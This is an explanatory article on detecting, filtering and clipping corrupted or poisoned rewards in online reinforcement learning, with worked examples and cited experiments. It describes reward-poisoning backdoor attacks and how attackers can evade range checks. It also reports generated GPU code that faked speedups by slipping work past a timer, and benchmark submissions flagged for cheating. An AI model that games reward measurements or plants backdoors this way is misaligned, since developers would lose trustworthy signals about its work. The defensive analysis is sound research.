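# Detecting and Filtering Corrupted Rewards in Online Reinforcement Learning

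## How a false reward reaches the critic, and how a filter is judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to train robots, recommendation systems and language models. In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps learning from each reward as it operates, usually without anyone inspecting the data first. A corrupted reward, which differs from the true reward because of noise, a fault or an attack, can therefore change the agent's behaviour soon after it arrives. Researchers have developed methods that flag such rewards, reduce their weight or replace them.

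### The learning loop

At every step the agent is in a state, a set of values that describes its surroundings. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a self-driving car. The car's state includes the positions of other cars and the colour of the traffic lights. Its actions are turning, accelerating and slowing down. It receives a positive reward for getting closer to its destination and a negative one for a collision. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The car has no direct access to the true state or the true reward, because it receives both through sensors, which can be wrong.

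Good actions often pay off late, so the agent needs an estimate of what lies ahead. The critic supplies it: a learned function that estimates the total future reward from a state, or from a state and an action. The usual way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning. Sutton set out the method in 1988 and found its earliest well-known use in Samuel's checkers program of 1959. In its simplest form the update is

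V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

where V is the critic's estimate for the state the agent has just left, V′ its estimate for the state the agent has reached, and r the reward received in between. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The step size α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and the one that the latest reward and next state imply.

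*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop for the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, in which no step checks whether the reward is correct. The agent samples an action from its policy, observes the reward and the next state, and adds the transition (state, action, reward, next state) to a replay buffer, a store of past experience. It then draws a random batch of 256 transitions from the buffer and uses them to update the critic with the temporal-difference error. It also uses them to update the policy, or actor, so that actions the critic rates highly become more likely.

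### What one false reward does

If α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the critic has settled at V = V′ = 10, a true reward of 1 gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the error is zero and V stays at 10. If a fault changes the reported reward to 100, the target becomes 109, the error becomes 99, and V jumps to 19.9 in one update.

Recovery takes much longer than the damage did. With V′ held at 10, each clean visit to the state removes a tenth of the remaining error, so an error of 9.9 takes 22 clean visits to fall below 1. If the state leads back to itself, V′ rises together with V, each clean visit removes only a hundredth of the error, and recovery takes 229 visits.

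The sign of the error also matters. A false reward of −100 drops V from 10 to −0.1, which would again take 22 clean visits to repair. An agent that favours states with high estimates tends to revisit a state whose estimate is too high, and those visits correct the error. But it avoids a state whose estimate is too low, so the 22 visits may never happen.

The error also spreads to the estimates for earlier states. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a commuter leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive and gets stuck in traffic. After 25 minutes, the commuter expects another 25. A temporal-difference learner raises the initial estimate from 30 toward 50 before the commuter gets home, because it moves each estimate toward the one that follows. This is much of the method's appeal, but it also lets a false reward affect states where nothing went wrong. Suppose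 a state one step earlier is also valued at 10, and the agent receives a true reward of 1 on the way to the state now valued at 19.9. The earlier state's target is 1 + 0.9 × 19.9 = 18.91, so its estimate moves to 10.89. The estimate for the state before that moves to 10.08. Both states received correct rewards, so a check on the rewards at those steps would find nothing to flag. When the critic is a neural network, the error can also spread because states share the network's weights, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for similar states.

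A replay buffer makes all of this worse, because the learner can train on the same false reward many times. The buffer that Vernade and colleagues use holds 100,000 transitions. With 256 draws at every step, an average transition is drawn about 256 times before newer ones replace it. By comparison, *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments* (2019) reports that the original deep Q-network reused each transition 32 times on average and later versions about 8 times. Reuse has tended to increase since then. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes four or more updates per step as common in top-performing agents. At four updates per step, with batches of 256, an average transition would be drawn about a thousand times.

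Replaying a false reward repeatedly keeps the critic's error from decaying. Suppose the buffer holds ten visits to the state from the example, nine with a reward of 1 and one with the false 100. The average stored reward is 10.9, so with V′ still at 10 the critic settles around 10.9 + 9 = 19.9. The single update raised the estimate to the same value, but now it stays there until new visits dilute the false transition or the buffer drops it.

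Some learners use prioritised replay, in which the chance of drawing a transition grows with the size of its temporal-difference error, on the reasoning that there is most to learn from large errors. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out that this favours noisy transitions, including those with noisy rewards, even where the critic's estimate is already close to the true average. If the chance is directly proportional to the error, a transition with an error of 99 is drawn 99 times as often as one with an error of 1. The standard scheme compensates by shrinking the updates from frequently drawn transitions, but this correction is complete only at its strongest setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that a corrupted transition can have a high error without being useful.

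### Where false rewards come from, and what limits them

Random noise is the least harmful source of false rewards. If it scatters reported rewards evenly around the true value, the critic's estimate varies more but stays correct on average. A stuck or miscalibrated sensor instead biases rewards in one direction for as long as the fault lasts, although nobody has designed the error to exploit the learner's weaknesses. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, name power grids and teams of robots as systems that collect data through sensors prone to both failure and attack.

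Hostile users are harder to spot, since a dishonest rating looks like an honest one. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), the same two researchers cite malicious human feedback and fake users who skew recommendation systems. Finally, an attacker may tamper with the channel between the environment and the learner, where they can read the true reward and pass on any other number. Deliberately corrupting rewards during training, by any route, is called reward poisoning. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work since 2021, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most attacks perturb the states the agent observes and relatively few target rewards.

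An attacker who could rewrite every reward would be setting the task, and no filter could help. Researchers therefore assume limits on the attacker, and a claim that a method is robust means little unless the reader knows which limits the method assumes.

The most important quantity is the contamination rate ε, the share of rewards, or of episodes, that the attacker can corrupt. The standard definition comes from the statistician Peter Huber. At each step, independently of the others, the learner receives a sample of the true reward with probability 1 − ε and a number from a distribution that the attacker controls with probability ε. Theorists usually require ε to be below one half. In this model the attacker chooses what to report but not when. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) also studies a stronger attacker who knows the task and everything the learner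 has observed. This attacker chooses when to attack, but the share of corrupt rounds so far can never exceed ε. At ε = 0.01, the attacker cannot corrupt any of the first 99 rounds.

Attackers may also be limited in the size of the rewards they report. A bounded attacker must stay within some range or incur a penalty for exceeding it, while an unbounded one can report any number. A fixed attacker applies the same distortion throughout, whereas an adaptive one responds to what the agent has done so far. The adaptive attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) sees the latest state, action and true reward, along with a record of the agent's past interactions, and incurs a penalty for going over budget. An adaptive attacker can in principle learn what a filter with a fixed threshold lets through and stay just under that threshold.

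A small example from the 2024 paper shows how much these limits matter. In a certain state, going left truly earns d and going right −d, and everything after that is symmetric, so left is better. With probability ε, the attacker reports −C for left and C for right. The learner averages what it receives, so left appears to be worth (1 − ε)d − εC. Suppose d = 1 and ε = 0.01, so about one reward in a hundred is false. Once C exceeds 99, left looks worse than right, and at C = 299 left appears to earn −2 and right 2. A larger C would push the estimates as far as the attacker likes. Maity and Mitra prove the general version for temporal-difference learning with a linear critic, showing that for any positive ε, the attacker can make the critic converge to any estimate. They also give an example with a large error at ε = 0.001.

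If the attacker has to keep C at or below 1, however, left appears to earn at least 0.98 and the attack fails. That is the argument for checking rewards against the limits of the task before trying anything more elaborate. Such a check does not catch small false rewards that stay within those limits. The same paper proves that on the worst-case task, every method has at least an even chance of an error in the value estimates on the order of ρ√ε/(1 − γ), where ρ measures how widely genuine rewards vary. False rewards within this ordinary variation cannot be distinguished from true ones. Because of the square root, cutting the contamination rate ε to a quarter only halves this minimum error.

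### Where a defence can act

A defense can intervene at three points between the arrival of a reward and the critic's update, and the running example (V = V′ = 10, true reward 1, reported reward 100) shows how they differ.

The learner can reject the transition before storing it. V stays at 10, and the false 100 never enters the replay buffer, so later updates cannot replay it. But rejection discards the whole transition, so if the 100 was genuine, the agent loses that experience.

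Another option is to accept the transition and limit its influence on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary critics minimise the squared error, so an error of 99 changes the estimate 99 times as much as an error of 1. A robust loss caps this effect. With a cap of 5, the first update moves V to 10.5 instead of 19.9. The false transition stays in the buffer and affects the critic each time it is drawn, but in the case of ten stored visits the critic now settles near 10.6 instead of 19.9. The critic still learns from genuine surprises, but more slowly, because the cap limits their effect too.

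The remaining option is to replace the reward with an estimate. If the learner independently estimates this state's reward at about 1.2, it can use 1.2 in the update, and V moves to 10.02. Maity and Mitra build the estimate from past rewards, which they store separately for each pair of state and action. They compute cut-off points from one half of these rewards, clip the other half to those points, and average the clipped values. The update uses this average in place of the newest reward. Because the average can be wrong in rare cases, they also discard estimates that fall outside a threshold, which narrows as data accumulate. This method uses every transition, but it depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and keeping a separate history for each pair works only when there are few enough pairs for each to recur.

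### Catch rate, false rejection rate and precision

A filter can miss corrupted rewards or flag genuine ones. The catch rate, usually called recall in machine learning, is the share of corrupted rewards that the filter flags. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine rewards that it flags. A filter can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything, or a false rejection rate of zero by flagging nothing, so neither rate means much alone. Most filters have a threshold, and adjusting it to catch more corrupted rewards also rejects more genuine ones.

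Precision is the share of flagged rewards that really are corrupted. Unlike the other two it depends on the contamination rate. Writing c for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate,

precision = εc / (εc + (1 − ε)f)

If 100 of 10,000 rewards are corrupted, a filter with a catch rate of 95% and a false rejection rate of 5% flags 95 of the corrupted rewards and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged rewards, or 16%, are corrupted. The filter classifies 95% of all rewards correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because genuine rewards far outnumber corrupted ones.

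The same filter looks quite different at other contamination rates:

| Contamination rate | Flagged, per 10,000 | Precision | Corrupted share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% | 0.6% |

This is the base-rate fallacy, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought into the study of attack detection. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed attacks do. The reward filter above has a similar problem, since its false rejection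 rate would have to fall from 5% to a little under 1% for its precision to reach even one half.

The analogy is limited because Axelsson worried about a security officer who learns to ignore the alarms, whereas most reward filters automatically discard what they flag. The last column of the table therefore matters more than precision. In the 1% case, the filter cuts the corrupted share of what reaches the critic from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900, but it also discards a twentieth of the genuine rewards. If that twentieth is random, the main effect is that the agent learns slightly more slowly. But filters tend to flag unusual rewards, and in many tasks those carry the most information, such as the reward a robot gets the first time it completes its job. Maity and Mitra make a related point in all three of their papers, that a learner has trouble telling genuine rewards from an attacker's when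 the genuine ones are sometimes very large. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing which genuine rewards it rejects as well as how many.

Precision can also mislead when the test conditions are unrealistic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain too many of those events. The example filter has a precision of 83% when 20% of rewards are corrupted, a convenient level for an experiment, but its precision would be 16% in service if 1% were corrupted. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that summaries based only on the catch rate and false rejection rate do not change with prevalence in this way. This is a good reason to report those two rates and let readers calculate precision for their own setting.

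### Why the final score is an indirect measure

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which rewards were false. Researchers can easily record this in an experiment because they corrupt the rewards themselves. Even so, many papers report only the trained agent's final performance, which is what users care about but is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

Some tasks hardly need protection from corrupted rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when an attacker with a limited budget can make an agent learn a particular policy, for a class of tasks with linear structure. Some of these tasks resist attack unless the attacker has a large budget, even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defence. A filter tested on such a task will score well whether or not it detects corrupted rewards.

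A policy also depends only on which action looks best, and large errors can leave that unchanged. In the left-or-right example, an attacker who uses C = 50 at ε = 0.01 cuts the apparent average reward for going left from 1 to 0.49. Left still looks better than right, so the final score is perfect even though the filter caught nothing. A filter with a high catch rate can still leave the agent with a poor score if it threw out the few rewards that marked success.

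The timing of the measurement also affects whether harm is detected. Wu and colleagues observe that the harm from an attack on a reinforcement learner may take many steps to appear, so a short run can end too early to show it. The harm may also be missing from results at the end of a long run, because the critic may have recovered by then. An agent that learns while in service will already have made bad decisions before that recovery.

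Where only scores are available, isolating the filter's contribution takes at least four training runs: clean and corrupted rewards, each with and without the filter. The two corrupted runs show how much harm the corruption did and how much of it the filter prevented. The clean run with the filter, which is easy to leave out, shows how much false rejections lower the score.

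## Checking rewards against the limits of the task

Most tasks limit what a reward can be. A robot that earns reward for distance covered cannot move farther in one step than its motors allow, and a customer who rates films from one to five stars cannot give seven. A range check flags any reward outside these limits. It needs neither training data nor a second sensor, and if the limits are correct, it never flags a genuine reward.

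### The range rule

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule in its plainest form. If L is the lowest reward the task can produce and U the highest, the check flags a reward r whenever

r < L or r > U

and passes everything else. With correct limits, a genuine reward always lies between L and U, so the false rejection rate is exactly zero. Every flag is then right, however rare corruption is, and the base-rate problem does not arise.

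An out-of-range reward proves that some sensor, program or person has supplied a false number, and the same source may have supplied other false ones within the range. It is therefore sensible to stop the updates, look for the cause, and treat recent rewards in the replay buffer as suspect, rather than just drop the reward and continue.

There is no such guarantee for the share of false rewards the rule catches, because that depends on how large they are. In the Atari game Qbert, where the standard benchmark keeps rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier poisoning methods TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Rathbun and colleagues report that the rule detects both methods in their examples with no false positives, but they do not report what share of the individual false rewards it flags.

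### What an attacker can still do within the range

A small example from the same paper shows that forcing an attacker to stay within the limits can be enough to defeat the attack. An agent has two actions in its starting state. One ends the episode immediately with no reward. The other leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted return of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ = 0.9.

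Suppose an attacker adds a false bonus to the action that ends the episode so that the agent will choose it. The bonus must exceed 9 to change the agent's choice, but genuine rewards in this task never exceed 1, so the range check flags any bonus above 1. A bonus of exactly 1 passes the check but leaves that action worth only 1, compared with 9 for continuing. At γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 99.

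The protection comes from the later rewards the agent would give up. If γ is below 0.5, the good action is worth less than 1 and a permitted bonus reverses the choice. It also reverses the choice at any γ if the two actions lead to nearly the same future.

Rathbun and colleagues tested how well the two older attacks work when their rewards must stay within the valid range. Both attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the agent take an action the attacker chose when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its observation. Otherwise, the agent behaves normally. TrojDRL uses a fixed bonus and penalty, while SleeperNets calculates their size during training. The researchers limited the rewards in both attacks to the range of genuine rewards observed so far. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The success rate is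 the average probability that the trained agent takes the attacker's action when it sees the trigger. The researchers used two poisoning rates for each task, and each cell below gives the result for the lower rate first.

| Task | Training steps poisoned | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 0.5% / 1% | 0.00% / 0.06% | 0.00% / 5.64% |
| Highway Merge (driving) | 7.5% / 10% | 1.47% / 1.50% | 3.27% / 1.20% |
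| Frogger | 0.1% / 0.3% | 45.92% / 0.00% | 44.00% / 4.42% |
| Pacman | 0.1% / 0.3% | 42.7% / 11.3% | 48.9% / 13.5% |
| Qbert | 0.1% / 0.3% | 19.98% / 55.6% | 15.38% / 22.5% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.05% / 0.1% | 83.95% / 86.96% | 53.35% / 54.04% |
| Breakout | 0.05% / 0.1% | 100% / 100% | 99.1% / 99.3% |

The limits nearly eliminate both attacks on the first two tasks and make no visible difference on Breakout. The researchers' explanation fits the small example. A Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without losing reward, so a small bonus is enough to make standing still worthwhile. In Highway Merge, the attacker's action often causes a crash, which ends the episode and all further reward. The task also gives only positive rewards, so the limits prevent the attacker from imposing a penalty. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately use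 such features to make a task harder to poison.

The middle rows are harder to interpret. Both attacks did worse on Frogger and Pacman when they poisoned more steps. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for SleeperNets on Qbert at the higher rate. Even an unpoisoned agent would sometimes take the attacker's action. Qbert has six actions, so an agent choosing at random would take it about 17% of the time, which is close to three of the four results for that game.

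These experiments measure the harm an attacker can do after evading the range check. No filter ran in them, so they don't provide a catch rate or a false rejection rate. Rathbun and colleagues also show that poisoning within the range can succeed, so a reward that passes the check may still be false.

### When the limits are guessed, learned or calculated

The zero false rejection rate holds only if L and U follow from the rules of the task. If an engineer guesses U too low, the filter will reject the highest genuine rewards every time they occur, and the agent will never learn from its greatest successes. If the guess is too high, the filter can accept more false rewards.

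If the system learns the limits from past rewards before a robot's first success, it will reject that success. If corruption is already present while the system learns the limits, a single false reward of 100 can permanently raise U to 100. Even a correct limit can fail because of a clerical error. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a learning system that ran the cooling in two commercial facilities, lists sensors whose units differed from those of the limits written for them.

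Some rewards have no obvious upper limit, such as the speedup of code for graphics processors (GPUs). In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write such code, with a reward equal to the speedup over a reference version. Fluctuations in the hardware occasionally produced large false speedups. Their rule treats a speedup as suspicious if it exceeds either 3 or twice the previous maximum, so a result of 2.9 is suspicious if the previous maximum was 1.4. The system then repeats the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

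The second measurement makes it acceptable to guess the limit. The finished system's median speedup was 1.42 and its largest was 120, so a hard limit at 3 would have discarded the best results. Under the rule that Li and colleagues used, a genuine speedup above the limit takes longer to measure but can still reach the learner. They don't report a false rejection rate, so it is unclear how many genuine results failed the 10% test.

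Repeating a measurement does not help if the method is flawed. In an early version of the system, 82 of 250 generated programs moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not monitor, which produced an apparent overall 18-fold speedup. Repeating the test on another GPU with the same timer would have given the same false result. Li and colleagues corrected the timer and added a second model that inspects the code whenever the reward rises sharply.

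Some tasks have a physical limit that can be calculated. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark for GPU code, calculates the shortest possible running time for each problem. It divides the number of arithmetic operations by the processor's peak speed, divides the amount of data by the peak memory bandwidth, and takes the larger of the two times. The limit for one problem is 0.06 milliseconds, so if a program appears to finish in 0.02 milliseconds, either it has not done the work or the limit was miscalculated.

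The limit itself can be wrong because the calculation considers only the shapes of the data, not its values, and can therefore miss legitimate shortcuts such as exploiting repeated entries. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to review both the program and the limit. They flagged 14.5% of submissions for cheating but do not report how many of these broke the physical limit. A program that takes 0.5 milliseconds but fakes a time of 0.1 would pass this check.

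### Limits that depend on the observation

A global limit has to allow the largest reward that any situation could justify, although most situations justify much less. A stricter check replaces L and U with limits that depend on the current observation, L(o) and U(o), where o is what the sensors recorded during the step.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for the distance it moves forward, as measured by an overhead camera, and it can move at most 0.10 m per step. During one step, the wheel sensors measure 0.03 m, accurate to within 0.005 m. A camera reading of 0.09 m would pass the global check because it is below 0.10 m, but it would fail the conditional check, which allows only 0.025 to 0.035 m. With the conditional check, a reward that passes can exceed the wheel reading by at most 0.005 m, instead of 0.07 m.

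If the 0.005 m is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error rather than a firm maximum, about 32% of genuine rewards fall outside the ±0.005 m band. Widening the band to three standard deviations, or ±0.015 m, reduces that share to about 0.3%. Over 10,000 steps, false rejections drop from about 3,200 to 27, but a false reward of 0.045 m now gets through. With the conditional check, catching more false rewards means rejecting more genuine ones, a trade-off that a range check with correct limits avoids.

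The error may also depend on the situation. A band that the engineer measured on a dry floor is wrong on gravel, where the wheels slip more. If the wheels turn far enough to move the robot 0.08 m but slip, so that it advances only 0.03 m, the check rejects a true report of 0.03 m and accepts a false one of 0.08 m. *Online Learning Based Mobile Robot Controller Adaptation for Slip Reduction* (2023) uses the gap between a robot's commanded and actual speed as a sign of how severely it is slipping.

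In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) used a check that depends on the observation when they taught a small two-legged NAO robot to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own cameras and sensors. The robot earns reward for approaching the ball, moving it closer to the goal and facing it. When the ball leaves the camera's view, the robot's estimate of the ball's position can drift or jump, and a jump toward the goal would look like progress.

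The reward formula therefore multiplies these three terms by a factor χ, which is 1 if the robot sees the ball throughout the step and 0 if it loses or regains sight of it. The formula also adds a penalty that grows to 0.5 during the first half second without a sighting, which encourages the robot to keep the ball in view. χ tests whether the observation was good enough to calculate a reward, whereas the wheel check tests whether the amount of reward is plausible.

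The bonus of 10 for scoring is the largest reward in the task, and χ does not apply to it. The system awards the bonus when the ball's estimated position crosses the goal line. Gao and colleagues note that this can happen without a real goal, so they counted physical goals separately when they evaluated the robot. The robot scored nine goals in 7,000 training actions, and after training it scored from all five test positions. These results do not isolate the effect of χ, because the paper includes no run without it and does not report what share of corrupted rewards it caught.

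A similar check can protect a robot that gets its rewards from a learned model, since such a model may give high scores to scenes unlike any in its training data. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) has the model estimate the robot's progress in two ways, forward and backward, and divides the difference by the average. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 differ by 0.4 and average 0.4, so the ratio is 1, while estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.18. When this ratio is large enough, the system ignores the new estimate and keeps the previous one.

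### When the sensor is wrong too

A failed conditional check shows only that the reward and the observation disagree. If the wheel sensor used for the check is stuck at 0.03 m, the check will reject every true report of 0.09 m, and the learner will lose its best data. If the same fault or attacker changes both the reported reward and the sensor reading to 0.09 m, the false reward will pass.

The check is also useless if the reward and the observation come from the same source. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught a four-legged robot to walk outdoors in about 20 minutes. The agent observed an onboard estimate of forward speed, and the reward depended on the same estimate. A check that compared the two would always pass, even when the estimate was wrong. Speed estimates on such robots are prone to error. *Gait in Eight* (2025) describes speed as both the main reward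 signal and the hardest quantity to estimate, because its robot had no foot contact sensors and the calculation adds up noisy acceleration readings.

The reward that Smith and colleagues used does limit the damage in another way. Its speed term is 1 if the speed lies between the target and twice the target, and it falls to 0 as the speed moves away from that interval. An absurdly high speed estimate therefore adds nothing to the reward, whereas a reward proportional to speed would have been higher than any before it. A moderate error that puts a slow robot's estimated speed inside the interval still produces the full reward.

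Engineers can also check the sensors before using them to check the reward. In the cooling project, they found physically impossible readings, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one value. They recalculated some of the bad values or inferred them from other variables, and dropped the rest from the training data. Automatic checks caught many of the problems that arose once the system was in service, but the team discovered others only by watching how the controller behaved. A stuck sensor can show a plausible value, so engineers need to check its recent history as well as its latest reading.

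### Clipping a reward instead of flagging it

Many learners clip rewards without flagging them, replacing any reward above U with U and any reward below L with L. In the running example, if the task's limits are −1 and 5, clipping turns the false 100 into a 5. The critic's estimate then rises from 10 to 10.4. It would rise to 19.9 without a defence and stay at 10 if the learner rejected the transition.

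The clipped reward is still false, and it is as large as the task permits. Clipping also removes the evidence of a fault, so the range check has to run on the raw reward. If the learner clips first, every reward will pass the check. A system can use both methods, so that the check raises an alarm and clipping limits the harm from anything that gets through. Clipping also bounds the remaining corruption, which some theoretical guarantees for robust learners depend on. At least one wireless network controller combines clipping with a statistical test.

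When Mnih and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games in 2013, they clipped the rewards, replacing every positive one with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that they could use the same step size for games with very different scoring scales. As a result, a 10-point event and a 200-point event gave the agent the same reward. Clipping became common for reasons unrelated to security, but Rathbun and colleagues point out that this kind of clipping can effectively erase the oversized rewards that older poisoning methods rely on.

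*AMDKernelVault* (2026) clips rewards for GPU code to limit the effect of noisy measurements. It pays a bonus for a speedup of s equal to 0.375 × (log₂ s)², up to a maximum of 1.5. Doubling the speed earns 0.375, and quadrupling it earns the full 1.5. A measured speedup of 100 therefore earns no more than a speedup of 4, whether it is real or false. The paper reports that typical speedups during training stayed well below the cap and that the cap's exact value made little difference, so it probably removed little genuine signal there. In a system like CUDA-L1, with speedups of up to 120, the same cap would give good and exceptional programs the same bonus.

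Li and colleagues instead subtract the average reward, divide by the standard deviation, and clip the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. They acknowledge that this restrains any single high reward, legitimate or not. Because the limits depend on the data, an outlier can still distort the other rewards. With nine rewards of 1 and one false 100, the average is 10.9 and the standard deviation is 29.7. The false reward becomes 3 and is clipped to 1.5, but each genuine reward of 1 becomes −0.33, so the learner treats nine correct results as worse than average. Clipping at fixed limits before calculating the average would reduce this distortion, provided the engineer knows the limits.

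## A running average filter in a wireless network controller

A range check accepts any reward within the task's limits, even one that is unusual for the learner receiving it. A stricter test compares each reward with earlier ones. This test has to adapt because rewards change as the learner improves. *RLPR* (2025), which describes a training method for language models, reports that the spread of rewards keeps shifting during training, so a fixed cut-off on that spread becomes too strict or too loose.

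Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, built an adaptive filter for a simulated radio transmitter. The transmitter must not disturb the licensed users who share its frequency band. It reaches its own receivers through a building-mounted panel that reflects or amplifies the signal. The agent controls the settings of the transmitter's antennas and the panel, and its reward is the receivers' combined data rate.

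The agent uses soft actor-critic, a learning method that trains one policy and two critics and encourages varied actions. When it computes a target, it takes the lower of the two critics' estimates to avoid overestimating. This does not protect against a false reward, because the same reward enters the target for both critics. The agent draws 16 stored transitions at every step, so the average transition is used in about 16 updates.

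### The algorithm

The filter works as follows:

1. The learner collects its first 10 rewards, which Tashman and Cherkaoui assume to be genuine, and calculates their mean m and standard deviation s.
2. It clips each new reward to between −2 and 2.
3. If the clipped reward r satisfies |r − m| ≤ 2s, the learner accepts it and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
4. Otherwise, the learner discards the whole transition.
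5. It updates m and s from recently accepted rewards only.

The critics and the policy train on the buffer even when the filter rejects the newest reward, so the learner loses one piece of experience but no training time.

If m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the filter accepts rewards from 0.3 to 0.7. When an attacker reverses a true reward of 0.6, the learner receives −0.6 and discards it. The filter needs little more than two stored numbers and one comparison per reward. Tashman and Cherkaoui wanted a defence that could run in real time on hardware with limited power. They rate the filter's computational demands as minimal, and those of training in several environments or using methods with formal guarantees as high or very high.

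### What the simulations found

In the simulated attack, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward or scales it down whenever the agent is doing well. Under the reversal attack, the undefended agent settled on a poor policy. With the filter, its average data rate was higher throughout training and more stable.

Tashman and Cherkaoui present their results as curves, each averaged over 10 random seeds. They give no numbers for the average rate without an attack, under attack or with the defence, so it is hard to say how much of the lost performance the filter recovered. They also do not report a catch rate, a false rejection rate or the share of rewards the attacker changed.

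They conclude that the filter removed corrupted rewards without harming normal learning, but they don't describe a run with the filter on but without an attack. The higher data rate under attack shows only that the filter did more good than harm in that case. The width of the band is also unclear, because the list of settings gives 2 standard deviations but the discussion of this result gives 1.

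The experiment tested the defence only against the reversal attack, although scaling did more damage in at least one of the undefended tests. Reversal is easy to detect in this task because a data rate cannot be negative. The reward formula does subtract a penalty when the panel amplifies without enough harvested energy, but the panel switches to amplification only when it has enough, so genuine rewards never fall below zero. A range check with a lower limit of 0 instead of −2 would therefore catch every reversed reward except zero, which reversal does not change, and would never reject a genuine one. The experiment does not show that the running mean and deviation improved on this simpler check.

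Scaling is harder to detect. With the band at 0.3 to 0.7, a true reward of 0.6 that the attacker reduces to 0.4 passes.

Measured detection rates can be low. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned preference data for image generators, detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned examples at a false rejection rate of 5%. Tashman and Cherkaoui also studied an attack that adapts to the learner's uncertainty, in *When Critics Disagree* (2026), but did not test the filter against it.

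### The band narrows by itself

Tests based on a mean and a standard deviation are much older than reinforcement learning. Astronomers call the repeated version sigma clipping. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a related test for a single outlier and restricts it to data that approximately follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

If the clean rewards are stable and normally distributed, the share within α standard deviations of the mean is erf(α/√2), where erf is the error function. *Herschel observations of B1-bS and B1-bN* (2012) uses the same formula to set its clipping threshold. For α = 2 the share is 95.4%, so the filter rejects about 455 in every 10,000 clean rewards.

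That figure assumes that s equals the true standard deviation. But the filter updates s from accepted rewards only, and these no longer include the extremes. If the band extends a true standard deviations to each side of the mean, the standard deviation of the rewards that pass, as a fraction of the true one, is

√(1 − 2aφ(a)/P(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and P(a) is the share of rewards that pass. At a = 2, φ is 0.054 and P is 0.954, which gives 0.88. The next band therefore extends only 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 true standard deviations, and the filter rejects 7.9% of genuine rewards. The rewards that pass this narrower band have a smaller deviation still.

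The table shows the process for both widths that Tashman and Cherkaoui mention. In each round, newly accepted rewards replace all those used for the previous estimate. Band widths are in true standard deviations on each side of the mean.

| Round | Band when set to 2s | Genuine rewards rejected | Band when set to 1s | Genuine rewards rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.6% | 1.00 | 32% |
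| 2 | 1.76 | 7.9% | 0.54 | 59% |
| 3 | 1.64 | 10.0% | 0.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 1.58 | 11.5% | 0.18 | 86% |
| Eventually | 1.45 | 15% | 0 | 100% |

With the 2s setting, the band settles near 1.45 true standard deviations and the filter rejects about 15% of genuine rewards, three times the nominal rate. If 1% of rewards are corrupted and the filter catches 95% of them, precision falls from 17% to 6%. A learner that averages over every reward it has accepted approaches the same limit more slowly.

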